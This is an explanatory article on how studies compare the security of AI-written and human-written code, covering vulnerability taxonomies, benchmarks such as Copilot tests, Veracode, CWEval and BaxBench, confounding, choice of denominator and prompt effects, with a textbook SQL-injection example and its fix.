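# Comparing the Security of AI-Written and Human-Written Code: Methodological Pitfalls

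## What is being compared when AI-written code is called less secure?

Programmers have quickly adopted large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and GitHub Copilot, to write code. In a 2025 poll of developers cited in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir et al., 2026), 84% used AI tools or planned to, but more distrusted the output (46%) than trusted it (33%). Part of the distrust concerns security. As *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad et al., 2021), an early test of Copilot, pointed out, a model produces the most likely continuation of the text it receives. The most likely code is not necessarily the safest, because the public code used to train models contains many insecure practices.

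Since then, researchers and security companies have published many measurements of AI-written code, meaning code whose text a language model produced, whether or not a person edited it afterwards. Many report that it contains more security flaws, or leaks more passwords and keys, than code people write. But these measurements do not all compare the same things. Some researchers give a model a set of programming exercises. Others watch developers work with and without an AI tool, or sort the changes in real projects by whether they show traces of an AI tool. The human-written code used as a baseline varies just as much, and some of the best-known studies have no human baseline.

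### Flaws and how people count them

A weakness is a type of coding flaw. The American non-profit MITRE keeps a numbered catalogue of them, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), in which CWE-89 is SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. Injection becomes possible when a program pastes a visitor's text straight into such a command, so that the database cannot tell the text from the instructions. In Python the flaw and its fix look like this:

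```python
# Flawed: the visitor's text becomes part of the command
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

# Fixed: the command and the visitor's text travel separately
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = %s", (name,))
```

If the visitor types `Ada`, both versions look up Ada. If the visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the flawed version returns every user, because the query now matches anyone whose name is empty or for whom 1 equals 1. The fixed version searches for a user with that exact text as a name and finds none. Other injection flaws work similarly but send the visitor's text elsewhere. In command injection (CWE-78) it reaches the operating system, and in cross-site scripting it reaches another visitor's browser as part of a web page.

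A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit in a particular program. The flawed line above is a vulnerability on a public login page, but only a weakness in a script that one person runs on a private laptop, where nobody else supplies the name. Pearce and colleagues deliberately did not assess exploitability. They marked a program as "vulnerable" if it definitely showed the characteristics of a CWE, so they counted weaknesses.

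Counting flaws is less simple than the numbering suggests, because the catalogue is a tree that runs from broad categories to specific ones. Pearce and colleagues give the example of a few lines of C that prompt the user for the number of items in a shopping list and reserve memory for that many without checking the number. They classify the code under improper input validation, a narrower entry for unchecked quantities, and two entries for excessive use of memory and other resources. Entering a negative number triggers another flaw, an integer wraparound.

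A CVE is a public record of one vulnerability in one product. A vulnerability in a released product can receive a CVE only after someone discloses it, so an undisclosed flaw has none, however serious it is. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker of CVEs that its makers trace to AI tools, lists CVE-2026-32021, for example. OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, kept a list of the people allowed to send it commands through the chat service Feishu, but it accepted display names as well as fixed IDs. An attacker could therefore choose a display name identical to an approved ID and gain permission to send commands.

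Most studies look for flaws much earlier than that, using a static analyser, a program that searches code for suspicious patterns without running it. Pearce and colleagues used GitHub's CodeQL. In a Python login page that Copilot had helped to complete, a CodeQL test suite covering 153 security properties flagged the database query as CWE-89. Each such warning is a finding, as is each remark by a human or automated reviewer. A finding may not be a vulnerability, for example when the analyser does not detect that another part of the program has already cleaned the visitor's text. Some weaknesses also cannot be recognised from the source code without knowing its surrounding context.

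Secrets are a separate matter. A secret is a credential that should not appear in code, such as a password or an API key (the string a program uses to identify itself to an online service). Even if the rest of the program is flawless, anyone who can read the code can use the credential for as long as it stays valid.

A commit is a saved change to a project, with a short message describing it. A pull request is a proposal to merge one or more commits into the shared version, so that other people can review them first. A commit message may end with a co-author trailer, a line such as `Co-authored-by: Claude` that names a second author. Some AI tools add this line automatically, but a developer can delete it. An AI-assisted commit has a trailer or other sign that an AI tool took part. How much of the change the tool wrote is usually unknown.

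### How much of the code is the machine's?

That last gap matters because AI authorship is a range, with autocomplete at one end. When Pearce and colleagues tested Copilot, it used the lines around the cursor to suggest a continuation as a person typed, showing its top-ranked option by default. The person could accept it, ignore it or open a window of alternatives. A function written this way may contain several accepted suggestions between lines typed by hand, and nothing in the finished file marks which lines were suggested.

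A developer using a chat assistant describes a problem, receives a block of code, pastes it in and usually changes something. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* analyzes 2,315 C, C++ and C# snippets from DevGPT, a collection of real developers' exchanges with ChatGPT. These snippets are closer to practice than a laboratory exercise, but they are ChatGPT's unedited answers, and the code the developers eventually committed could be better or worse.

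An agent such as Claude Code or Devin takes an assignment, edits several files, runs the tests and can open its own pull request. The human only gives the instructions and reviews the result, and the review can take anywhere from ten seconds to an hour.

At the far end is the application that nobody read. "The whole point of vibe coding is not reading it afterward," Hanqing Zhao, a researcher who works on the CVE tracker, said in Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, a university news article of April 2026. (Zhao's advice was to read it anyway before release, as one would a junior developer's pull request.)

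All of this is AI-written code, but the same model making the same mistakes can leave very different code in a project depending on whether a person reviewed its output first, and how carefully. Attribution, which means deciding whether an AI, a person or both wrote a piece of code, also relies on poor records. Gao and colleagues note that many developers do not say which parts a tool generated.

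### Three differences that share a headline

A study's target quantity is the exact difference it is meant to estimate, defined by the outcome, the groups compared, and the tasks. "AI-written code is less secure" can refer to at least three different target quantities.

The same-task difference is the difference in security between a model's unedited code and human code for the same task. It is the relevant difference for someone who plans to use the model's code without reading it.

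The with-tool difference is the difference in security between the code developers produce with an AI tool and the code they produce without one. It reflects everything that happens between the suggestion and the saved code, such as edits, rejected suggestions and misplaced trust. An experimenter can estimate it by giving the tool to only some participants. Schneier's *Code Written with AI Assistants Is Less Secure* quotes the abstract of one such experiment, which used a model that is now very old. Participants with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without it. Participants who trusted the AI less and worked harder on their prompts produced fewer vulnerabilities. Everyone with access had the same model, so the result depended partly on how people used it.

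The labelled-code difference compares code labelled as AI-written in real projects with unlabelled code. Developers decide when to use an AI tool, and no experimenter assigns their tasks. The unlabelled code may well include AI-written code too.

These three comparisons can differ even on which code is less secure. In a hypothetical firm, developers make risky changes to the login and payment systems and routine changes to text and layout. The table below gives invented figures for the share of changes that contain a flaw. Developers who use the AI tool start from the model's draft and catch two-thirds of its flaws before saving.

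| Kind of change | Model alone | Developer alone | Developer with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Routine | 6% | 4% | 2% |

On both risky and routine changes, the model does worse than the developers on the same task. But the developers check its drafts so well that using the tool halves their flaw rate. Now suppose the firm makes 400 changes, half of them with the tool, and labels every change made with the tool. The developers use the tool mostly for hard work, so the 200 labelled changes consist of 150 risky and 50 routine ones, of which 15 + 1 = 16 are flawed. The other 200 consist of 50 risky and 150 routine ones, of which 10 + 6 = 16 are flawed. Both groups have a flaw rate of 8%. Comparing them by label would therefore show no difference, even though the model writes worse code than the developers and the tool improves the developers' code.

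The labelled-code result also depends on which changes developers use the tool for. If they used it for all the risky changes and none of the routine ones, 10% of labelled changes would contain a flaw, compared with 4% of the rest. If they did the reverse, the figures would be 2% and 20%, even though neither the model nor the developers had become any better or worse at writing code.

In this firm, the kind of work is a confounder, something that affects both the use of AI and the security of the code. The developer's experience may be another. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026), a review of 24 studies, lists developer expertise among the key influences on quality. If beginners also use AI more than veterans do, a comparison by label is partly a comparison of beginners with veterans.

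A selection effect is a distortion caused by how code, tasks or people entered the sample. For example, if developers deleted the co-author trailer from every change they had carefully reworked, only the carelessly checked changes would still have it.

Many published comparisons use a rate ratio, which is the rate in one group divided by the rate in the other, so 1 means no difference. In the invented firm, the ratio is 1.5 for the model against the developers, 0.5 for developers with the tool against developers without it, and 1 for labelled changes against the rest.

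The unit used for the rate can also reverse the answer. If the tool let the same developers make four times as many changes at half the flaw rate, the firm would release twice as many flawed changes. The rate would fall when measured per change but rise when measured per developer or per month.

### Which difference the best-known figures concern

Six sets of figures come up again and again in discussions of AI and code security, and they are spread across all three differences.

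- Pearce and colleagues found weaknesses in about 40% of the 1,689 programs that Copilot completed in 2021, which supplies the model's half of a same-task difference, with no human baseline.
- Veracode, a company that sells code scanners, reported that models introduced a vulnerability in 45% of test cases in *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) and in roughly 44% of tasks in its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), again the model's half alone. An October 2026 update lowered the figure to 38%, according to Vonk (2026) in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*.
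- CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025), from a company that sells an AI code reviewer, gives a labelled-code difference: 1.7 times as many issues per pull request where there were signs of an AI co-author, and up to 2.74 times as many for security issues.
- The security company Apiiro uses "10×" twice in *4x Velocity, 10x Vulnerabilities* (2025), once for the findings of AI-assisted teams against those of other teams, which bears on the with-tool difference, and once for the growth in monthly findings from AI-generated code between December 2024 and June 2025, which is a trend over time and none of the three.
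- In GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), from a company that sells secret detection, the leak rate is 3.2% for commits made with Claude Code against 1.5% for all public commits on GitHub, a labelled-code difference in secrets.
- The 74 CVEs that Georgia Tech had traced to AI tools by spring 2026 belong to the labelled side of a labelled-code difference, and they are a count, with no rate and no comparison group.

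## What do failure rates on test prompts show?

The 40% of Pearce and colleagues and the 45% of Veracode both come from benchmarks, fixed sets of programming tasks that testers give to models under the same conditions. Building a security benchmark takes four steps:

1. The testers choose weaknesses, often from MITRE's yearly list of the 25 most dangerous, and drop those that nobody could recognise in a short piece of code.
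2. They write tasks in which the weaknesses can occur. A request to sort a list leaves no opening for SQL injection, so they ask for something like a function that looks up a customer by name.
3. They send each task to the model, often many times, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.
4. They judge every answer with a static analyser, by eye, or by running the program and attacking it. Then they divide the number of failures by the number of answers.

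The result is a failure rate on tasks that all contain an opening for a flaw. Most ordinary code has no such opening. Suppose one function in ten in a project has one, and the model fails on 40% of those and on no others. Then 4% of the project's functions have a flaw. If only one function in fifty has an opening, the figure is 0.8%. The benchmark measures the 40% but not how common the openings are.

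A model's failure rate also doesn't show whether the model writes safer code than people do. A model that fails on 40% of the tasks is safer than programmers who fail on 60% of them, but it fails twice as often as programmers who fail on 20%. A few benchmarks have people do the tasks too, but none of those below does.

### How Copilot got its 40%

Pearce and colleagues tested Copilot in August 2021, when it was still a technical preview. They wrote 89 scenarios, short unfinished programs designed so that "a naive functional response could contain a CWE", and asked for up to 25 completions of each. The 40% pools three experiments of quite different kinds:

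| Experiment | Scenarios | Programs | With the weakness | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 weaknesses, in C and Python | 54 | 1,084 | 477 | 44.0% |
| One SQL task in 17 versions | 17 | 407 | 152 | 37.3% |
| Hardware designs in the language Verilog | 18 | 198 | 56 | 28.3% |
| All | 89 | 1,689 | 685 | 40.6% |

The paper reports 40.73% for the total, but its counts give 40.56%. Almost a quarter of the programs are answers to slightly different prompts for a single SQL task.

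Several marking rules lowered the figure. The researchers checked each scenario only for the weakness it was written to test, so a login function with an SQL injection passed if the scenario concerned password storage. Code also passed if it built a dangerous SQL command but stopped before sending it to the database, or if it did the wrong job, such as updating a record when the prompt asked for its deletion. The 40% is therefore probably too low as a rate of flawed answers to these prompts, though it would be far too high for code in general if opportunities to introduce flaws are rare.

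The choice of which weaknesses to test matters at least as much as how the code is marked. None of Copilot's 18 completions had the flaw being tested in a task about redirecting web requests, but all 24 did in a task about memory in C. Across the scenarios for each weakness, 19% of completions were open to cross-site scripting, while 88% used a memory address without checking that it was valid. The same tool would therefore have had a failure rate of 19% or 88% on a benchmark that tested only one of these two weaknesses.

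Pearce and colleagues acknowledged that their scenarios were artificial, that real code is messier and gives the model more context, and that they might have too few samples per scenario to draw statistical conclusions. They also left out seven of MITRE's 25 weaknesses, including missing authorization, mostly because they don't show up in a single file of code. The study therefore has no results for some of the mistakes that security reviewers worry about most.

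### The replication on a newer Copilot

Two years later, *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) repeated the 29 Python scenarios from the main experiment and reported that the share of vulnerable suggestions had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%.

The starting figure contains a copying error. For a scenario about connecting to a database, the replication's table lists the original result as 1 vulnerable program out of 22, but the original table has 11 out of 21. Correcting that row gives 219 out of 571, or 38.35%, the Python figure Pearce and colleagues published. The fall is then 11.1 percentage points instead of 9.3.

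But the measuring tool had also changed. Pearce and colleagues had written their own CodeQL queries for hard-coded credentials and for one task about unpacking archives. These queries did not run on the newer version of CodeQL, so Majdinasab and colleagues used others. In the four affected scenarios, 30 of 72 programs were counted as vulnerable in the first study and 0 of 53 in the second. Without those scenarios, the share of vulnerable programs falls from 37.9% in the first study to 31.3% in the second, a drop of 6.6 points. Some of the improvement in the four scenarios may be real, since in February 2023 GitHub had added a filter that targeted hard-coded credentials, among other things. The data are not enough to tell how much of the improvement came from the filter and how much from the new queries. Majdinasab and colleagues name the CodeQL version as one reason for the change in results.

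Other differences affect the denominator. Unlike the original study, the replication treated two suggestions as duplicates if they differed only in variable names or comments. The replication also reports two totals, 411 suggestions in its table and 447 in its discussion. The new rate of 25.06% in its introduction matches the same 112 vulnerable suggestions divided by 447.

Copilot did not improve on every type of task. On the three tasks that involve loading untrusted YAML data, the vulnerable share rose from 20 out of 68 to 35 out of 57. On the three about storing passwords, it fell from 40 out of 61 to 3 out of 46. But in one of those password tasks, most of the new suggestions contained errors, and the reviewers counted this broken code as not vulnerable.

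### Veracode and the average that did not move

Veracode's benchmark consists of 80 tasks in Java, JavaScript, Python and C#. In each task, a model completes code that it could write securely or insecurely, and the prompt does not mention security. The tasks cover SQL injection, cross-site scripting, weak cryptography and log injection, which lets an attacker forge log entries when a program logs a visitor's text without removing line breaks. Veracode checks the code with its own static analyser, so any errors it makes affect the results.

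Veracode has tested more than 100 models this way. The average pass rate was 55% in 2025, about 55% in its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), and 56% in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*, reported the result much as Veracode did.

The average pass rate hides large differences between flaw types and between programming languages. *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026) gives pass rates of 87% for cryptography, 83% for SQL injection, 15% for cross-site scripting and 12% for log injection. The pass rate was 63% for Python tasks and 30% for Java tasks. The models differed much less. Of the 11 newly tested in July, the best, GPT-5.5, passed 68% and the worst, Qwen3.7-max, passed 50%. Veracode could have produced almost any average between 12% and 87% with the same models by changing the mix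 of flaw types.

It is also unclear which models the 56% covers. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) presents it as the average across four rounds of testing and more than 100 models. The same release gives 51% for coding models and 52% for general-purpose models. By size, it gives 53% for large models and 51% for both medium and small ones. No weighted average of 51% and 52% can equal 56%, so the breakdowns must cover a different set of models from the headline figure. Perhaps one covers every model ever tested and the other only the newest, but the release does not explain the difference.

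Even with a clear definition, an unweighted average over a changing set of models can hide progress. In an invented example, a first round tests three large models that pass 60% of tasks and one small model that passes 40%, for an average of 55%. A year later, each model's successor scores six points higher, but the testers now include two large models and two small ones. The new average is (66 + 66 + 46 + 46) / 4 = 56%, a rise of only one point. The average also counts rarely used models as much as popular ones, so it does not describe the AI-written code that people receive.

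Reported improvements call for the same caution. In October 2026 Veracode tested 18 models and announced its first meaningful gain, with the average pass rate up from 56% to 62%. Vonk's breakdown by flaw type shows that cryptography went from 87% to 87.4%, SQL injection from 83% to 83.7%, and cross-site scripting from 15% to 18%. Log injection must therefore account for most of the rise. Vonk also pointed out that neither the blog post nor the press release gave the number of tasks in each category, which makes it hard to know how much a few points mean.

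Veracode's reported top scores are inconsistent. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared the top score of 73%, which Veracode (2026) called a record, saying the previous high was 68%. But in November 2025, Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini and 70% for GPT-5 on what it described as the same 80-task benchmark. Compared with those results, the top score rose by one percentage point in about a year.

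Following particular families of models is a better way to look for progress. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models from seven developers, including three successive generations from each, on the same 119 tasks. In every family, the newest generation produced code that was both working and secure more often than the oldest. But nearly all the models still failed nearly all the time on log injection, much as in Veracode's July results. So "stalled" fairly describes progress on some flaws but not the models' overall record, at least on these tasks.

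### Does insecure code have to work?

Veracode also reports that almost 100% of the models' code has correct syntax. This means the code compiles, but it may not do what the prompt asked. For example, a function that returns nothing compiles, and no attacker can exploit it. If a benchmark checks only for security flaws, a model can score well with code that doesn't do the task.

A July 2026 study by Ilya Kabanov, of The Weather Report, checked both whether AI-written code worked and whether it was secure. Checkmarx, which sells application security tools, paid for the study but said it neither designed the tests nor influenced the conclusions. According to *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026), Kabanov gave 200 tasks to two of Google's Gemini models (3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Some tasks came from CyberSecEval,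 a benchmark of short snippets, and others from SusVibes, which places the model inside a real open-source project that once had a vulnerability. Between 83% and 95% of the answers worked, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation of models. Only 24% to 36% both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was meant to provoke.

Lagonsin adds that two-thirds to three-quarters of the working answers contained the flaw. The lower figure is slightly too high. If both ranges refer to the same tasks, the best model produced secure, working code 36% of the time and working code at most 95% of the time, so at most 1 − 36/95 = 62% of its working answers were flawed. Subtracting 36% from 100% gives about two-thirds, but that remainder includes answers that did not work.

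The slip is small here, but it shows why the denominator needs stating. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) designed the *CWEval* benchmark to keep the categories apart. Each task is to write a single function, which is then tested twice, once to check that it does its job and once on an input crafted to trigger the flaw. They also wrote two solutions to every task, one that works but is insecure and one that passes both tests. The secure solution proves that the model could have met both demands, and the insecure one proves that the functional test does not catch the flaw by accident.

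Suppose a model gives n answers, of which p work and b both work and are secure. Then p − b answers work but are insecure. The fraction (p − b)/n is the chance that a request produces code that appears fine but is insecure. Dividing by the working answers instead gives (p − b)/p, the chance that working code is insecure. The second rate matters more to someone who tests that code works before using it, because they discard the broken answers.

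The two can lead to different conclusions about the same models. The table below shows how Google's flagship models performed on the CWEval tasks, based on Santos de Moura and colleagues' results for a single attempt per task. Missing figures are calculated from the ones they print.

| | Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 69% | 94% |
| Works and is secure | 38% | 66% |
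| Works but is insecure, out of all answers | 31% | 28% |
| Works but is insecure, out of working answers | 44% | 30% |

The insecure share of all answers hardly changed, and the difference is not statistically significant. The insecure share of working answers fell by about a third. Both results are correct, and they differ because the newer model gave working answers to many prompts where the older model's answers were broken. Some of those new working answers were insecure, which kept the first rate up even though the model's working code became safer overall.

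Counting only working answers can also skew the comparison. A weak model may solve only the easy tasks, so its rate covers just those, while a strong model's rate includes the hard ones too. If the hard tasks are also harder to solve securely, the strong model is at a disadvantage. The safest practice is to publish n, p and b.

The problem is greater for larger programs. *BaxBench* (2025) tests models on writing whole backends, the part of a web application that runs on the server. Its 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks. The testers first check whether each backend works, then attack the ones that do. Their attacks succeeded against around half of the working backends. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found that many systems still failed to produce a backend that ran. Because the figure of around half covers only working backends, the share of all answers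 that were both working and safe is lower, and it can be very low for a weak model.

### How much depends on the prompt

In an early test of how much a prompt can change the result, Pearce and colleagues used 17 versions of an SQL task. The original version produced 6 vulnerable completions out of 25. Replacing the word "remove" with "delete" in a comment gave 9, and asking for the code "in a secure manner" gave 10, although with 25 samples such differences could easily be chance. The surrounding code had a much larger effect. None of 18 completions was vulnerable when the file already contained a safe database function, compared with 17 of 18 when it contained an unsafe one. A test prompt with no surrounding project therefore leaves out the strongest influence on that model's results.

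Newer models respond differently to security instructions. In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Code build six web applications twice, once from a neutral description and once with security requirements added. After checking the scanners' warnings by hand and adding his own tests, he confirmed 51 findings in the neutral versions and 24 in the versions with security requirements. All 13 findings rated critical or high were in the neutral versions. But he generated each version only once, so he could not separate the prompt's effect from random variation between runs, and he made no causal claim. He also warned against comparing his absolute counts with benchmark scores, because he had written the tasks himself.

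His larger experiment, *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), used the same design. He wrote 100 descriptions of web applications and had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, build each one once with and once without an added paragraph of security requirements, for a total of 400 applications. The paragraph reduced the average number of scanner findings per application from about 20 to between 13 and 14. The reduction was estimated at 35% with a statistical model (95% confidence interval: 29% to 40%). Nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit the findings.

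The security paragraph in the prompts told agents to hash passwords with a named algorithm, protect forms against forged requests, and set secure session cookies. The experiment therefore doesn't quite show that simply telling an agent to be secure removes a third of its flaws. The same instructions appeared even in the prompt for a page that asks for a visitor's name and greets them, which had no passwords or accounts. Among comparable JavaScript applications whose descriptions included no users, 95% declared a login or session package when the prompt contained the paragraph, compared with 45% when it did not.

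The applications therefore differed in size and function as well as in how carefully the agents had written them. The average number of outside software packages an application declared roughly doubled, from about 3 to more than 6. High-severity findings fell from 103 to 54 in the agents' own code but rose from 198 to 344 in outside packages, so the total increased. Andročec names this confounding as the most serious threat to the study. He suggests adding a placebo paragraph of the same length, and another version that demands the same protections but forbids new packages. Until someone runs those tests, the 35% is the effect of this particular paragraph as a whole, including its length, its level of detail and the extra features it causes.

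Shorter instructions seem to help less. In Kabanov's study, a reminder to follow security best practice raised the share of working, secure answers by only 1 to 8 points on the tasks in real projects. Asking the models to list possible attacks before writing any code brought the share to between 43% and 49%. Adding a security review afterwards brought it to between 47% and 56%, but took four to five times as much computing. Telling the models to reason harder did not improve security and halved the number of working solutions.

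The models often wrote insecure code even when they could identify the right defence. Kabanov found cases in which a model named the defence in its plan and then left it out of the code. Patir and colleagues found the same gap between models' answers to 6,382 questions about secure coding rules and their code for the CWEval and BaxBench tasks. A failure rate from prompts that do not mention security therefore measures the model's default behaviour. This is useful because many users never mention security either, but the rate can change considerably when a user or an agent's built-in instructions mention it.

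### What a fixed set of tasks is good for

The benchmarks are still useful for comparing models, which requires tasks that models fail often enough to show differences. In a random sample of everyday requests, most tasks would offer no opportunity for a security flaw, so testers would need an enormous number of answers to see any difference. Giving every model the same tasks also removes a large source of noise, because a hard task is hard for all of them. Veracode similarly argues that its consistent method makes the trend in its series reliable. That claim is reasonable for a model and its successor tested on the same 80 tasks, but weaker for an average across a set of models that changes from round to round.

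Fixed tasks can also show when a newer model writes less secure code. In one CWEval task, models must write a search function. Early models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek used a plain text search. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that the newest flagships instead treat the user's search term as a regular expression (a search pattern), so an attacker can submit one that takes the computer a very long time to process. GPT-5.6 Luna was also less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 weaknesses with the highest failure rates, which developers who switched because the newer model was better overall would have had no reason to expect.

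However, a ranking applies only to the kind of task it was based on. In the CWEval tasks that involved checking a signed login token, 73% of the working answers in Go were insecure, compared with only 4% in Python. The standard Python library for this task requires the programmer to name the signing method before it reads a token, so the models had little chance to make the mistake. The insecure Go answers accepted any method from the same family. Much of the difference comes from the library and very little from the model, so a team that writes Go would learn little about this flaw from a ranking based on Python.

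## What happens when people and models write the same function?

The benchmarks of Pearce and colleagues, Veracode and others measure a model's failure rate but include no human code for comparison. One way to get a human baseline is to have models write functions that people have already written. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, did this for 787,562 functions in Python, Java and C. Their study extends *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), which covered only Python and Java.

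The method has four steps:

1. The researchers took human functions that came with a docstring, a short description of what the function does. The Python and Java functions came from CodeSearchNet, a collection of code from popular GitHub projects, and the C functions from a similar collection called TheVault.
2. They removed the body of each function. This left the docstring and the signature, which is the line that gives the function's name and inputs.
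3. Three models each wrote a new body from those two pieces, using at most 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).
4. The researchers ran Semgrep, a static analyser, on every version with the same security rules and counted its findings.

The three models were DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and an OpenAI model that differed by language. For Python and Java it was gpt-3.5-turbo, whose answers another team had already collected, and for C it was the newer gpt-oss-20B. The table shows the share of functions in which Semgrep reported at least one finding.

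| | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.55% | 8.02% | 8.02% | 5.72% |
| Java | 3.00% | 8.18% | 19.56% | 6.14% |
| C | 8.90% | 9.38% | 9.11% | 6.72% |

In Java, every model had at least twice the human share. In Python, Qwen2.5-Coder's share was almost the same as the human share. In C, two models were slightly worse than people and Qwen2.5-Coder was better. This was partly because Qwen2.5-Coder left many C functions empty or malformed, and Semgrep cannot report findings in those.

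Cotroneo and colleagues reported that the models produced, on average, about 18,000 more flagged Java functions than people did, but this average conceals large differences between models. The surplus was about 7,000 for Qwen2.5-Coder and almost 37,000 for DeepSeek-Coder, with gpt-3.5-turbo in between.

These models are also much older than the paper. The gpt-3.5-turbo answers date from April 2023, and the others are fairly small open models released between 2023 and 2025. When Improta and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B rewrite 1,000 of the Python functions and 1,000 of the Java ones, it produced fewer functions with security findings than gpt-3.5-turbo in both languages. The table is therefore a poor guide to the tools programmers use in late 2026.

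### Four answers from the same C functions

The C results show how much depends on what the researcher divides by. Semgrep reported 58,061 findings in the 280,518 human functions and 48,222 in the same number of gpt-oss functions. But the human functions averaged 26.41 lines and the gpt-oss functions only 14.51. The rate per line is the number of findings divided by the number of functions times their average length:

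- Human: 58,061 / (280,518 × 26.41) = 0.0078, or 7.8 findings per 1,000 lines.
- gpt-oss: 48,222 / (280,518 × 14.51) = 0.0118, or 11.8 findings per 1,000 lines.

| | Human | gpt-oss | gpt-oss ÷ human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings per 100 functions | 20.7 | 17.2 | 0.83 |
| Findings per 1,000 lines | 7.8 | 11.8 | 1.5 |
| Functions with any finding | 8.90% | 9.38% | 1.05 |
| High-severity findings | 13,565 | 5,941 | 0.44 |

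Depending on the measure, one could accurately report that gpt-oss's code had 17% fewer findings than the human code, about 50% more, or 56% fewer serious findings. gpt-oss had more flagged functions but fewer findings overall, because its flagged functions averaged 1.8 findings each, compared with 2.3 for the human ones.

The severity figures differ because people and models made different mistakes. Half the findings in the human C code were classic buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory it has reserved. The models had fewer of these but more race conditions (5,231 for gpt-oss against 3,089 for people), in which something changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it. "High severity" is Semgrep's label for patterns whose risk is clear whatever the surrounding code, so it does not mean that anyone has demonstrated an attack.

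In Java, DeepSeek-Coder's code had 10.9 times as many high-severity findings as human-written code, but in C it had 15% fewer. DeepSeek-Coder was the same model in all three languages, so the use of a newer OpenAI model for C cannot explain the reversal on severity.

The right rate depends on the question. Someone who needs to copy a file will use one function to do it, however long it is, so the rate per function describes their risk. The rate per line is useful for comparing whole projects of different sizes, but it makes shorter code look less secure. If a ten-line function and a twenty-line function open the same file in the same unsafe way, the ten-line function has twice the rate per line even though it is no easier to attack.

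The per-line figures are also only approximate. Improta and colleagues left unparseable functions out of their length measurements, while the calculation above applies the average length to every function, including those. The average length also differs between the two papers. Qwen2.5-Coder's Python functions averaged 4.47 lines in the 2025 paper and 7.23 in the 2026 paper, although the number of findings is identical. The model's rate of findings per line is therefore 3.8 times the human rate with the 2025 lengths and 2.4 times with the 2026 lengths. Its rate per function is 1.3 times the human rate in both papers.

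In Python and Java, the code from all three models had more findings per function and per line than the human-written code, as well as more flagged functions and more high-severity findings. The size of the gap depended on the measure.

### Do both versions do the same job?

Counting per function is fair only if the two versions do the same thing, and Improta and colleagues did not test that. Testing it would have required test suites for almost 800,000 functions from arbitrary projects, and no such suites exist. They say their results should not be taken as evidence about correctness.

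They suspect that the models' code is shorter because it often omits error handling, unusual cases and input checks. A separate analyser for general defects gives this some support. It found 17,435 unused inputs in the human C functions, 22,567 in gpt-oss's, 52,932 in Qwen2.5-Coder's and 87,606 in DeepSeek-Coder's. An input can go unused for good reason, such as when every function in a family has to accept the same list. But a function that receives a size limit and never uses it is probably not enforcing the limit.

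Omissions can bias the comparison in either direction. If the human version deletes temporary files and the model's version does not, the model's version looks safer because it can't delete the wrong file. If the model leaves out a check on the file name, its code is less safe, and the analyser may or may not flag the omission. Researchers can't tell which has happened from the length of the code.

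Santos de Moura and colleagues note that a solution that does nothing avoids every weakness. DeepSeek-Coder returned no code for 19,612 of the Python prompts and 19,071 of the Java prompts, and these empty responses count as functions without findings. Excluding them raises the model's share of flagged functions from 8.0% to 8.6% in Python and from 19.6% to 21.4% in Java.

Testing a sample would be feasible. The framework in *CodeBenchGen* (2024) started from 5,000 Python functions in CodeSearchNet, the same collection that Improta and colleagues used, and ended with 1,931 that had working tests. Testing a couple of thousand pairs would give a good idea of how often the models' versions work correctly. However, to keep the tests simple, the framework first discarded functions whose keywords suggested input or output, such as reading a file. Unsafe handling of files and outside data is a large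 part of what security analysers look for, so the functions that matter most here are harder to test.

### When the model writes more than the person

The models' code isn't always shorter. In *Human vs AI*, Lee, Ju and colleagues (2026) took 113 questions about C programming from Stack Overflow and used the first version of each accepted answer as the human code. They then put each question to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro three times, which gave 339 files per model.

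The researchers looked for calls to risky functions in C's standard library, such as `strcpy`, which copies text without checking that it fits into the space reserved for it. A programmer can use these functions safely, so they ran three static analysers to find the unsafe uses. The human-written code contained 57 risky calls, and the analysers flagged 31 of them. GPT-5's code contained 917, and the analysers flagged 316.

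Lee and colleagues concluded that models use risky functions more often than people do, but that people use them more dangerously. (In one sentence of their results, they write that people used more of them, but this contradicts their abstract and counts.) Their published figures are also enough to calculate rates per file and, roughly, per line.

| | Human | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
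|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged share of risky calls | 54% | 34% | 42% | 44% |
| Flagged calls per file | 0.27 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Flagged calls per 1,000 lines | 10 | 11 | 10 | 12 |

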